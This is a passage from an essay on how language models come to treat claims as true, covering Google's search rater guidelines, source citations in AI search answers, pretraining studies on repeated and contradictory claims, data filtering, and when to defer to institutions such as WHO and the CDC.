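Google also has people judge its results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had about 16,000 of these raters in 2023, all employed by outside companies. They follow Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), a public 182-page manual. The edition of 11 September 2025 was still current in October 2026.

Raters give two main scores. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its purpose. Needs Met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, measures how well a result serves the person searching. If someone searches for one bridge and gets an excellent page about another, the page could score high on Page Quality but low on Needs Met.

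Raters base part of the quality score on experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, which Google shortens to E-E-A-T. Trust is the central one, and the other three help raters assess it. For a page about the bridge, experience might mean having crossed it, expertise might mean training in engineering, and authoritativeness might mean being the source people normally consult about it.

Google also requires raters to research each site's reputation. They should prefer what reputable independent sources write about a site to the site's description of itself, and they can ignore traffic figures, which Google doesn't consider evidence of either a good or a bad reputation. For shops, however, a large number of detailed and credible customer reviews may be evidence of a good reputation. Reputation also depends on the topic, since a site that people rely on for funny videos may be a poor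 source of financial information.

Google sets a stricter standard for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where content could seriously affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Evacuation routes for a tsunami clearly qualify, a weather forecast might, and a list of music award winners probably doesn't. To identify these topics, Google suggests asking whether a careful person would turn to experts to prevent harm, or whether most people would be happy just to ask their friends.

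On these topics, raters consider whether a page is accurate and consistent with well-established expert consensus, and they judge a site's reputation by what experts in the field say. Google warns that harmful pages can look official or expert, and tells raters to check even pages on government and university websites.

Raters don't have to be experts. Google wants them to represent ordinary people in their area, and asks them to spend a few minutes examining each page's main content. Raters with no medical training can't usually establish what doctors agree on in that time, so they have to rely on signs of reputation, much like the layperson in Goldman's paper. In one example, Google concludes that people can trust the medical information on the Cleveland Clinic's website, citing a Wikipedia article, backed by news reports, about the clinic's standing among US hospitals. Google also tells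 raters to search Google for such evidence, so its rankings affect the evidence that raters use to judge those rankings.

### What the ratings affect

No single rating can move a page up or down in Google's results. Google points out that people could never rate every page on the web. It uses ratings to measure how well its search engine works and to provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results that can improve it. Rijo adds that, according to court records, Google's ranking systems also learn partly from the ratings.

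Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in court in October 2023 that Google combines ratings of individual results into a score for each search, and those scores into an overall score from 0 to 100, which it calls information satisfaction. He estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the overall score by about half a point. Because that score averages over a broad sample of searches, a tiny change in it could still mean a large change for the searches affected.

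In what Google calls a "side-by-side" test, raters also compare results from the current search engine with results from a version Google is considering. According to Rijo, Google ran 124,942 of these tests in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests and 16,871 experiments on live traffic, and launched 4,781 changes.

Ratings can affect pages that no rater has seen. Suppose engineers test a change that gives more weight to medical societies in searches about vaccines. If raters consistently prefer the new results and Google adopts the change, it will apply to every page on the subject. In July 2018, Google rewrote much of its quality guidance for raters around expertise, authoritativeness and trust. A few weeks later, a search update sharply changed the rankings of health and medical sites. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish that the new guidance caused the shift.

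Google's John Mueller said in May 2026 that the guidelines were "not a guide for search ranking". The trade site Search Engine Roundtable replied that they were still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Both can be right, because the guidelines don't contain the ranking formula but do define much of what Google counts as an improvement when it changes the formula.

### What AI search products cite

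In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 167,551 citations from AI search products' answers about 128 brands in 13 languages. In the largest part of the data, which covers Nordic and Baltic markets, about 18% of domains (3,863 of 21,033) received 80% of the citations. Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of 12 languages. If AI products rely on the same popular sites, their answers can agree without being independent.

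About 82% of the citations in that part went to sites that Żatuchin did not classify as associated with a brand. Companies' own websites therefore seem to make up a minority of the sources, although the classification doesn't establish who legally owns each site.

The way a researcher groups sites can change how important they appear. In answers about 57 Polish brands, four recruitment sites together received 637 citations, more than twice Polish Wikipedia's 297, but they averaged only about 159 each.

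These figures describe answers about brands, and answers about medicine or history may draw on different sites. Żatuchin also cautions that the displayed citations don't show the complete retrieval process. A system may fetch pages it never cites, and its links don't show how the model weighs the pages it has fetched.

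## How pretraining handles repeated and contradictory claims

Ordinary pretraining turns conflicting pages into probabilities for the next word without checking which page is right. A model scores well by predicting the text as written, errors included, so the number of documents that make a claim directly affects what the model learns.

### Why prediction reproduces frequencies

Suppose 100 training documents contain the words "the bridge opened in", and the next word is 1931 in 70 of them and 1933 in the other 30. The documents are otherwise alike, so nothing before the year gives a clue to which one is coming. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to 1931, with the rest going to 1933. For each document, the training program charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The average penalty, called the loss, is:

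loss = −0.7 × ln(*p*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

An even split, with *p* at 0.5, gives a loss of 0.693. Setting *p* to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.765, because the 30 documents that give 1933 now add so much to it. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.7 ÷ *p* equals 0.3 ÷ (1 − *p*). The solution is *p* = 0.7, with a loss of 0.611. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) states the general rule that this kind of loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those in the data.

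The 0.7 describes only what the documents say. If the bridge really opened in 1933, a model that has learned its training text perfectly gives the correct year a probability of 30%.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the system picks words from these probabilities. If it picks them at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 70% of its answers will be 1931. If it always picks the most likely word, every answer will be 1931, and the user will see no sign of the 30 contradicting documents. This may partly explain why the models that Pan and colleagues tested so often recalled only one of two published accounts.

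Each copy of a document also counts as much in the loss as the original. Suppose 60 of the 70 documents that say 1931 are copies of a single page. Developers commonly remove duplicates before training, and if they caught all 59 extra copies, 11 documents would say 1931 and 30 would say 1933. The best value of *p* would fall from 70% to 27%, and 1933 would become the most likely answer. But software that looks for matching text can easily miss a copy that a blogger rewrote in new words, and each rewrite it misses counts as another document.

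Scattered errors do less damage than shared ones in pretraining too. Suppose 40 of 100 documents give the correct year, 1933, and the other 60 are spread evenly over ten wrong years. A model that matches these frequencies gives 1933 a probability of 40% and each wrong year 6%, so its most likely answer is correct even though most of the documents are wrong.

How often a subject appears in training data can matter, as well as how often a claim does. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models false statements about capital cities and checked whether they still answered from memory. Of the 31 models, 17 did so clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, didn't show this pattern. They may have trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly, or the researchers' word counts, which came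 from a general collection of text, may not match the models' training data.

When a model learns two contradictory claims, one doesn't necessarily erase the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave GPT-2 XL extra training on short, mostly invented biographies of 2,000 people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university they attended. The researchers then read a provisional prediction from each layer of the model. Until about layer 40, its predictions grew more certain at the same pace as those of a comparison model that had seen only one biography per person. In the last eight layers, the comparison model's predictions kept growing more certain, while those of the model trained on contradictions grew less certain as probability moved to competing answers. Three other models behaved similarly.

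Pham and colleagues could sometimes flip an answer by copying the activity of one layer from the comparison model. For the invented biographies, copying the best layer worked in 21.4% to 66.5% of cases, depending on the model. For conflicts built from real facts, the highest rate in any model was 42.5%, so a developer could not rely on this method to correct a specific mistake.

### Random errors and consistent ones

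Frequency matching implies that a true claim has no advantage over an equally common false one. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets, the errors were random. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In other sets, one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. A rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets would always give 2x + 5 for this problem.

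Because each problem appears once right and once wrong, a model that only matches frequencies assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and 50% to all the wrong answers together. To compare models with that baseline, Krestnikov summed the probabilities of all the wrong answers the error-making program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) assigned the correct answer 59.0% of the combined probability of correct and wrong answers, and 59.4% on a separate set of problems.

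Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which exaggerates the correct answer's advantage. A model that gives the correct answer half the probability and can't predict which of 12 errors will appear may split the other half evenly, at about 4% each. The correct answer then leads any single error by 50% to 4%, even though the model has no preference for correct answers. When Krestnikov counted only the one error that was in the training text, the correct answer's share rose from 59.0% to 77.6%. The same models scored 87.4% on the usual measure, which is how often the correct answer is the likelier of the two. These two figures overstate the advantage over chance about threefold and fourfold, respectively.

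Against the main consistent false rules, the correct answer had no advantage at any of the four model sizes. The models favoured it 43.5% to 48.8% of the time. These figures were below 50% largely because the false answers were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among answers of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models also favoured original Wikipedia paragraphs slightly less than half the time over versions in which Krestnikov consistently swapped names, so that every "France" became "Japan".

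When a consistent error was more common than the truth, the models favored the error. With 60% of the training texts following the false rule, the smallest models rated the false answer likelier in 72% of test pairs, and with 80% they did so in 90%. Random errors had less influence, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct answer a probability of 36.1%, well above the 20% expected if they had simply matched its frequency in the training texts.

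The difference seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error. In one test, Krestnikov used a single digit in each problem to determine which wrong answer appeared, a pattern the models could learn. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share fell to 43.4%, compared with 54.9% for random errors, and models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed a similar gap. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular wrong answer in the training text. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models moved towards the false pattern or only became less sure of the correct one.

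Krestnikov reports other exceptions. In the main experiment, models smaller than 86 million parameters assigned the correct answer less than 50% probability even against random errors, and the smallest assigned it 18.6%. This is partly because small models put some probability on answers that never appeared in training. On the separate set of problems, the correct answer's advantage already appeared at 12 million parameters. Another exception was a consistent false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Against this rule, the largest of the four models still assigned the correct answer 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result, and has withdrawn an earlier claim that models favour truth because it is easier to compress.

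These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the percentages may not carry over to larger models or to facts like the bridge's opening date. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out the answer to a new problem, but it can't calculate when a bridge opened. I therefore expect an isolated fact to be even less protected from false claims than the mathematics was, especially from a myth that everyone repeats in the same form.

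### How models learn to favour some sources

The calculation with 100 documents assumed that they differed only in the year. Real documents also differ in style and often name their sources, and a model can learn that some kinds of text agree with the rest of its data more often than others.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a text's style affects which of two conflicting claims a model favors. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. One set appeared in five biographies in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five biographies in another style, so neither set appeared more often. After further training on these biographies, LLaMA 2 rated the newspaper version likelier than the social media version 60.7% of the time, and likelier than the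 novel version 63.9% of the time. It rated the version in correctly spelled biographies likelier than the one in misspelled biographies 59.5% of the time.

The preference varied a lot by type of fact. Models favored newspapers over novels 80.1% of the time on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. They still favored newspapers 64.8% of the time when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so the preference wasn't just a matter of matching the test's style. In the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

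Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style when texts in that style tend to agree with other texts. To test this, they made up two groups of newspapers that gave conflicting facts about invented people. For some of these people, they added neutral biographies that backed the first group's facts over the second's by nine to one. For the others, the model saw only one report from each group. After training, the model tended to favour the first group's facts about the others too. When both groups had equal backing, the preference stayed close to 50%.

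In one version, the model could learn this even though every report came from the same publication and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. Li and colleagues could also erase the preference for newspaper style by giving newspapers and novels equal backing, and reverse it by giving novels nine times as much backing as newspapers.

This resembles a track record, but it is checked against other documents instead of the facts. A newspaper that agrees with nine copies of a rumour could gain as much weight as one that agrees with nine independent witnesses. The evidence about pretraining is indirect because Li and colleagues ran these tests on an already pretrained model.

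In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found that labels can affect how much a model learns from new text. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then trained a model on definitions that linked aliases to names and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-letter tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while those with the other never did. For example, a mismatched definition might say that an alias meant Socrates when the answers described someone else.

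The researchers then gave the model new definitions under both tags, this time without questions or answers. When they tested it on the new aliases, its answers relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. When the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time, the model absorbed even that tag's occasional false definitions more than the other tag's occasional true ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data and don't know whether ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

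### Training with web addresses

Developers could label real text with the domain name of the site it came from, such as en.wikipedia.org. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that puts this name in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% leaves the names out so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% across ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without domain names. The ordinary model needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%.

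Gao and colleagues found that the improvement didn't depend on the model recognising reputable names like Wikipedia. When they replaced every domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. Labelling which documents came from the same site was enough, though the model may still have learned during training which groups were useful.

The addresses also gave users some control over the finished model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address in front of the question, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. So a source label can change a model's answers, and can draw out correct answers that the model doesn't give by default. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, training with addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. But training on 50%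 more ordinary text raised it almost as much, to 37.8%, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

Ahdritz and Kleiman describe models trained this way as small proofs of concept that lack the later training commercial models get. They expect more capable versions to be better at distinguishing good sources from bad ones.

### Choosing the text

Quality filters and extra training passes over some sources can reverse which claim is more common in the training text. Suppose 70 blogs date a bridge's opening to 1931, and 30 history sites date it to 1933. If a quality filter keeps 30% of the blogs and 90% of the history sites, 21 documents with the 1931 date and 27 with the 1933 date remain. A model that matches these frequencies gives 1933 a probability of 56%, up from 30% without the filter. If the developer also trains the model on the remaining history sites twice, that probability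 rises to 72%.

OpenAI used popularity to filter the training data for GPT-2 in 2019. It collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, a score based on other users' votes. These votes are better evidence of what interests people than of what is true.

For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI filtered web pages for quality with a classifier trained to recognise pages that resembled a reference collection of books, Wikipedia and the pages chosen through Reddit. Pages with higher scores were more likely to stay in the training text. Training also went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times, but covered less than half of the filtered web collection. For LLaMA, in 2023, Meta trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random web pages, and discarded pages that didn't look like references. Wikipedia's editors, who have their own rules about sources,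 therefore affected which other pages were used to train the model.

Text can resemble a good source without being one. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. It favoured newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores tracked neither literary prizes nor ratings of how factual news sources were. Such a filter could therefore give some communities less weight without making the remaining claims more accurate.

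### What recent open datasets do

Newer filters mostly select text that seems educational or helpful. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, reviews the classifiers behind several large open datasets and notes that they use only a document's text, not who published it or who links to it. However, some developers also block particular sites.

Votes still have some influence. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier behind DCLM, a widely used dataset. The classifier's examples of good text are AI-written instructions and answers, and top-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-2's filter selected pages by their votes, whereas DCLM's uses top-voted answers as examples of a style that other pages can match. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality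 Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a multilingual filter whose examples of good text include exam questions, conversations with AI assistants and material based on Wikipedia.

The FineWeb-Edu dataset's developers had a large language model rate pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar score, based on human ratings, for how well a page suits school education. Solar Open's developers kept the top 50% of pages in one phase of training and the top 35% in a later one.

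Developers have also become more systematic about repeating documents during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting documents into 20 quality tiers and setting how many times the model trains on each tier, following a method from OLMo 3, an earlier open model. The model can therefore train several times on a claim in a high-tier document but only once, or never, on the same claim in a low-tier one.

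These scores depend partly on how a page is written. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas checked. Across three classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to passing a threshold of 3. These figures are approximate because some rewrites may have accidentally changed the content. Someone could make a false claim more likely to reach a model's training text by writing it like an encyclopedia article.

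Link popularity still matters earlier, when a crawler collects the pages. Common Crawl, the organisation whose web archive supplies much of this text, uses a measure called harmonic centrality to decide where to crawl. A site scores higher if it takes fewer links to reach it from the rest of the web. Ostendorff, who works there, simulated a crawl that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. Visiting the most central sites first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many pages rated highly by a quality classifier as visiting in random order, depending on the classifier. If each site's quality had been known in advance, the crawl would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

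Ostendorff also found that roughly half of the variation in quality scores was between sites, with the rest between pages on the same site. The classifiers aren't given site names, but they still score some sites higher than others. "Quality" here means predicted usefulness for training, which developers usually judge by test scores. A page can be useful in that sense and still have the wrong date.

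Some researchers doubt that filtering will remain useful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The filtered versions worked better when computing power was limited, but with enough of it, the larger models did best on the unfiltered text. These models could even benefit from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

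Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted other text and performed on some standard tests, so their results don't show that unfiltered text makes a model's facts more accurate. They acknowledge that false content could do harm if it looked just like good text, though they did not find large amounts of such content in Common Crawl. If developers stopped filtering, they would lose one way of reducing the weight of unreliable pages, and the number of pages making a claim would matter more.

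## When to defer to an official institution

A developer can have a model follow official institutions rather than the answer that appears on the most pages. How well this works depends partly on whether the institution is deciding something or reporting it.

### Authority to decide and authority on facts

When a court convicts a defendant, the verdict itself makes that person a convict. The verdict is often strong evidence that the defendant committed the crime, but it doesn't settle the matter, because courts sometimes convict innocent people. If an appeal court cancels the conviction, the person's legal status changes, but the facts of the crime stay the same.

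Registrars establish some facts and only record others. In many countries a company begins to exist when a registrar enters it in the register, so the entry settles the date. On a birth certificate, however, the registrar only writes down a date that a parent or a hospital supplied. In the invented bridge example, the city council can decide the bridge's name, its speed limit and the day the city celebrates its anniversary, but not when the first cars crossed, so the "1932" on its website is only testimony.

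Even when an institution's decision settles a matter, the page announcing it can contain a typing error. US law allows for such errors in the United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject into titles. Congress has enacted some of these titles as law in their own right. The others are only provisional evidence of the law, so if their wording differs from the statute that Congress passed, the statute prevails.

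### The argument for deference

The usual argument for deference on questions of fact is that outsiders should believe what an institution reports because it has procedures that catch errors, it is held accountable for its mistakes, and outsiders can't check its work.

When a company applies to sell a drug in the US, statisticians at the Food and Drug Administration can reanalyse patient-level data that outsiders rarely see. A model without that data has little basis for disagreeing with them about whether the drug lowered blood pressure in a trial.

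An institution's review procedures make only the statements that go through them more reliable. A city might have two engineers check every load limit on its bridges and let a summer intern write the history page. The load limits and the history page appear on the same official website, and a reader can't tell from the address which one was checked.

Accountability can also push errors in one direction. A regulator that approves a dangerous drug may face hearings and bad press, while patients harmed by a delay in approving a good drug may never find out. Suppose a regulator therefore approves 60% of safe drugs and 2% of unsafe ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a drug is safe by 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or 30. Its refusal multiplies the odds that a drug is unsafe by only 0.98 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.5. Its approvals therefore deserve much more deference than its refusals. Officials face no accountability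 at all for some mistakes. For example, a city employee is unlikely to lose a job for misstating the year a bridge opened.

Outsiders can check some of an institution's work. Specialists employed elsewhere can often follow its reasoning, and a layperson can at least find out whether a journal has retracted a study the institution cites. People who can't check the work usually can't check whether the staff followed the procedures either. Their ignorance is a reason to rely on someone competent, but the institution may not be competent.

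The argument also compares the institution with an amateur working alone. An agency can be much more reliable than a layperson and still be less reliable than the specialists who disagree with it. A model that can retrieve both the agency's position and the specialists' has to choose between them.

### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what deferring involves. Joseph Raz, writing about politics, held that an authority's word pre-empts, or replaces, a person's other reasons. Linda Zagzebski later extended the idea to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects their view and argues that an expert's word is evidence to weigh with everything else.

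Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may know she is late, but she doesn't weigh her lateness against the law. In the same way, someone who accepts an authority's belief keeps her own evidence but stops using it. Zagzebski thinks this is justified if the person has conscientiously judged that believing the authority is more likely to lead her to the truth than working out the answer herself.

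Raz's main argument is about track records. Suppose an agency answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a reader answers 70% correctly, with independent errors. On average they disagree on 34 questions out of 100, and the agency is right on 27 of those. A reader who always follows the agency gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets only 80.

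Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a light would flash red or green. When it flashed green 75% of the time, people tended to guess green about 75% of the time, which made them right on about 62.5% of flashes. Rats chose green every time and were right on 75%.

The case for pre-emption is strongest when the reader's own judgement is unreliable. Lackey describes someone who is bad at recognising sexism but has a colleague who is excellent at it. If the person weighs the colleague's opinion against their own impressions, the prejudice that distorted those impressions may distort the weighing too. This is a hard case for the evidence view because more deliberation could make the answer worse.

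Lackey replies that a reader can do better than the rats by following an authority except when its claim is highly doubtful. Suppose the reader in the example overrules the agency on 6 questions out of 100. If she is right on 5 of them, her score rises from 90 to 94, but if she is right on only 1, it falls to 86. The result therefore depends largely on whether she can recognise when she knows better. Lackey adds that even always following the agency wouldn't require pre-emption, since a reader could treat its claims as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else.

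The hard cases for pre-emption involve outrageous claims. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She thinks the patient would be more confident that the dose is too high than that the doctor is reliable, and so would stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can see the order is absurd only by comparing it with what he already knows, which pre-emption rules out. Her own example is a churchgoer whose pastor, a trusted moral authority, teaches that women are morally inferior to men. If the whole community agrees, the churchgoer may never doubt the pastor, and on the pre-emption view the churchgoer's belief that women are inferior is rational.

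Lackey says people should treat experts as advisers, much as jurors do when each side in a trial calls its own expert. An adviser should be able to explain a conclusion and answer questions about it. By that standard, an official page that sets out its evidence deserves more weight than one that only states a conclusion. But the explanation still has to be sound, and the models that Pradhan and Goley tested gave weight to impossible statistics that sounded rigorous.

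An instruction to copy drug doses from the approved label and ignore every other source is an example of pre-emption. The instruction makes sense if the model would otherwise weigh the sources badly. The better a model is at weighing evidence, the more accuracy it loses by ignoring everything except the label.

### Which of Goldman's tests a model can use

Deciding whether to defer is hardest when experts or institutions contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for this situation, and a model has the clearest advantage over a layperson in judging one of them, the arguments. It can check a calculation or compare a summary with the study it describes. In Goldman's account, a layperson often has to rely on indirect signs, such as one expert answering every objection while the other answers none. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect practice at debating.

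A model with a search tool can also quickly check whether other experts agree, although their agreement is weak evidence if they all relied on the same report. US courts have used a similar test. Under a 1923 rule, they admitted scientific testimony only if its method was generally accepted in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several criteria, along with peer review.

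A model can easily read an expert's credentials, but they are harder to verify and may be in the wrong field. A model can often look up who funds an expert or who appoints an agency's director. Such interests are a reason for caution, but they don't make a claim false. Track records are the least available of the five, because few people have scored institutions' past statements for accuracy. A record can also become out of date when the staff or procedures behind it change.

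*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically, that philosophers should give up on Goldman's problem, partly because laypeople's attempts to solve it won't reliably lead to better-justified judgements. A model that can follow the technical arguments is in a better position than those laypeople, but on a new question even specialists may not yet know the answer.

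### The WHO and airborne transmission

The World Health Organization (WHO) had the power to decide whether COVID-19 was an international emergency, so its declaration in January 2020 settled that question. It could not settle how the virus spread by declaration. On 28 March 2020, it stated on social media, as a fact, that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets that fall quickly to the ground, and advised people to keep a metre apart and wash their hands.

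A WHO scientific brief published the next day noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. This was weak evidence against airborne transmission. Most known infections were among close contacts, but people standing close together can inhale fine particles as well as be hit by droplets. Both routes would produce this pattern, so it barely changed the odds between them.

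Some of the disagreement was about the word "airborne". In hospital infection control, it usually described diseases such as measles, which spread over long distances in particles smaller than about five micrometres. Many aerosol scientists used it for any infection that people inhale from the air. There was also a practical disagreement about whether ventilation and better masks mattered. In July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, with the support of 239 scientists. They argued that people could inhale the virus indoors at distances beyond a metre or two, and called for better ventilation.

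Goldman's tests would not have settled this easily, because the question required two kinds of expertise. WHO's advisers had credentials in infection control, while many of the scientists who challenged them were experts on how particles move through air.

Days after the appeal, WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It first used the word "airborne" for the virus in its public guidance in December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist for most of the pandemic, said in 2022 that WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. In April 2024, WHO published new terminology, agreed with several public health agencies, that defines airborne transmission as inhaling infectious particles at any distance, a definition that clearly covers COVID-19.

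In April 2020, a model that fully deferred to WHO would have told users that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it might have given them no reason to open a window. A model that gave WHO no special weight could have noticed that the evidence for this claim was weak, but it would also have given no extra weight to WHO's correct statements that 5G networks didn't spread the virus and that garlic didn't prevent it.

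A partly deferential model could have reported WHO's position, explained that the case data couldn't rule out inhalation, and suggested fresh air as an easy precaution. By July it could have added that hundreds of scientists disagreed with WHO. WHO wanted strong proof before it would call the virus airborne, so its denial was weaker evidence than a confirmation would have been, as with the cautious drug regulator.

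### Institutional capture and the CDC's page on autism

WHO's mistake could have happened in an institution whose staff were all trying to get the answer right. Institutional capture is a different problem. It occurs when people with a stake in a conclusion gain control over what an institution publishes. Suppose an agency normally endorses 95% of true claims of some kind and 5% of false ones, so its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19. A captured agency endorses the claim whether or not the claim is true. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance of capture should therefore use a multiplier of (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2), which is only 4.

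Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November it replaced that page with a new version, *Autism and Vaccines*. It calls the earlier message "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that no research has ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk. According to the footnote, which the news outlet NOTUS quoted, the heading stayed because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee.

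There are strong signs that the CDC has been captured. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was a longtime anti-vaccine advocate, as FactCheck.org notes in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports that the previous CDC director, Susan Monarez, lost the job after 29 days, following a clash with Kennedy over access to COVID-19 vaccines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that several former CDC officials no longer trusted what the agency posted on subjects such as vaccine safety. One of them, Daniel Jernigan, described Kennedy's approach as "decision-based evidence making".

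The CDC makes a similar accusation about its own past, saying on its new page that federal agencies had spread the old statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". Since each side can accuse the other of letting its aims shape its conclusions, evidence from outside the agency is especially useful. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted in Pharmacy Times, cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and said they showed no link between vaccines and autism. In December 2025, a WHO expert committee reaffirmed that the evidence showed no causal link.

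The CDC has a point that there are gaps in the research on vaccines and autism. Most of the best-known studies are about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. For the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to accept or reject a causal link. But no study can rule out every possible effect of a vaccine, only effects above a certain size, and a lack of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism. The CDC acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association for MMR, but still objects that observational studies cannot prove causation.

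Other parts of the page are weaker. The CDC notes that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a role. That figure measures the belief's popularity, and most parents can't separate a vaccine's effects from signs of autism that would have appeared at that age anyway. The CDC also cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from aluminium in vaccines, but highlights a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one subgroup. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons and no real effect exists in any of them, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance.

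In July 2026, the CDC replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the rest of the page stayed the same. Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith and agreed to support the nominee to lead the CDC, but said the page was still wrong. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, objected that researchers know a great deal about autism's causes, which are primarily genetic. The CDC was accountable to someone, but it made the edit as part of a negotiation over a nomination and left the page's main claim in place.

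NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* also found that in early September the CDC's page still described a 2010 study linking the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys. The study's publisher had retracted it in May 2026 because of fundamental flaws in its methods. A model with a search tool could find the retraction without knowing any immunology.

On 10 August 2026, President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccine recommendations and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. A week later, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's research project had still produced no evidence of a link.

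A model that fully deferred to the CDC would have told parents on 18 November 2025 that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, and two days later that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. The CDC had changed its answer without any change in the evidence. If the model also fully deferred to WHO, it would have had to accept two incompatible positions.

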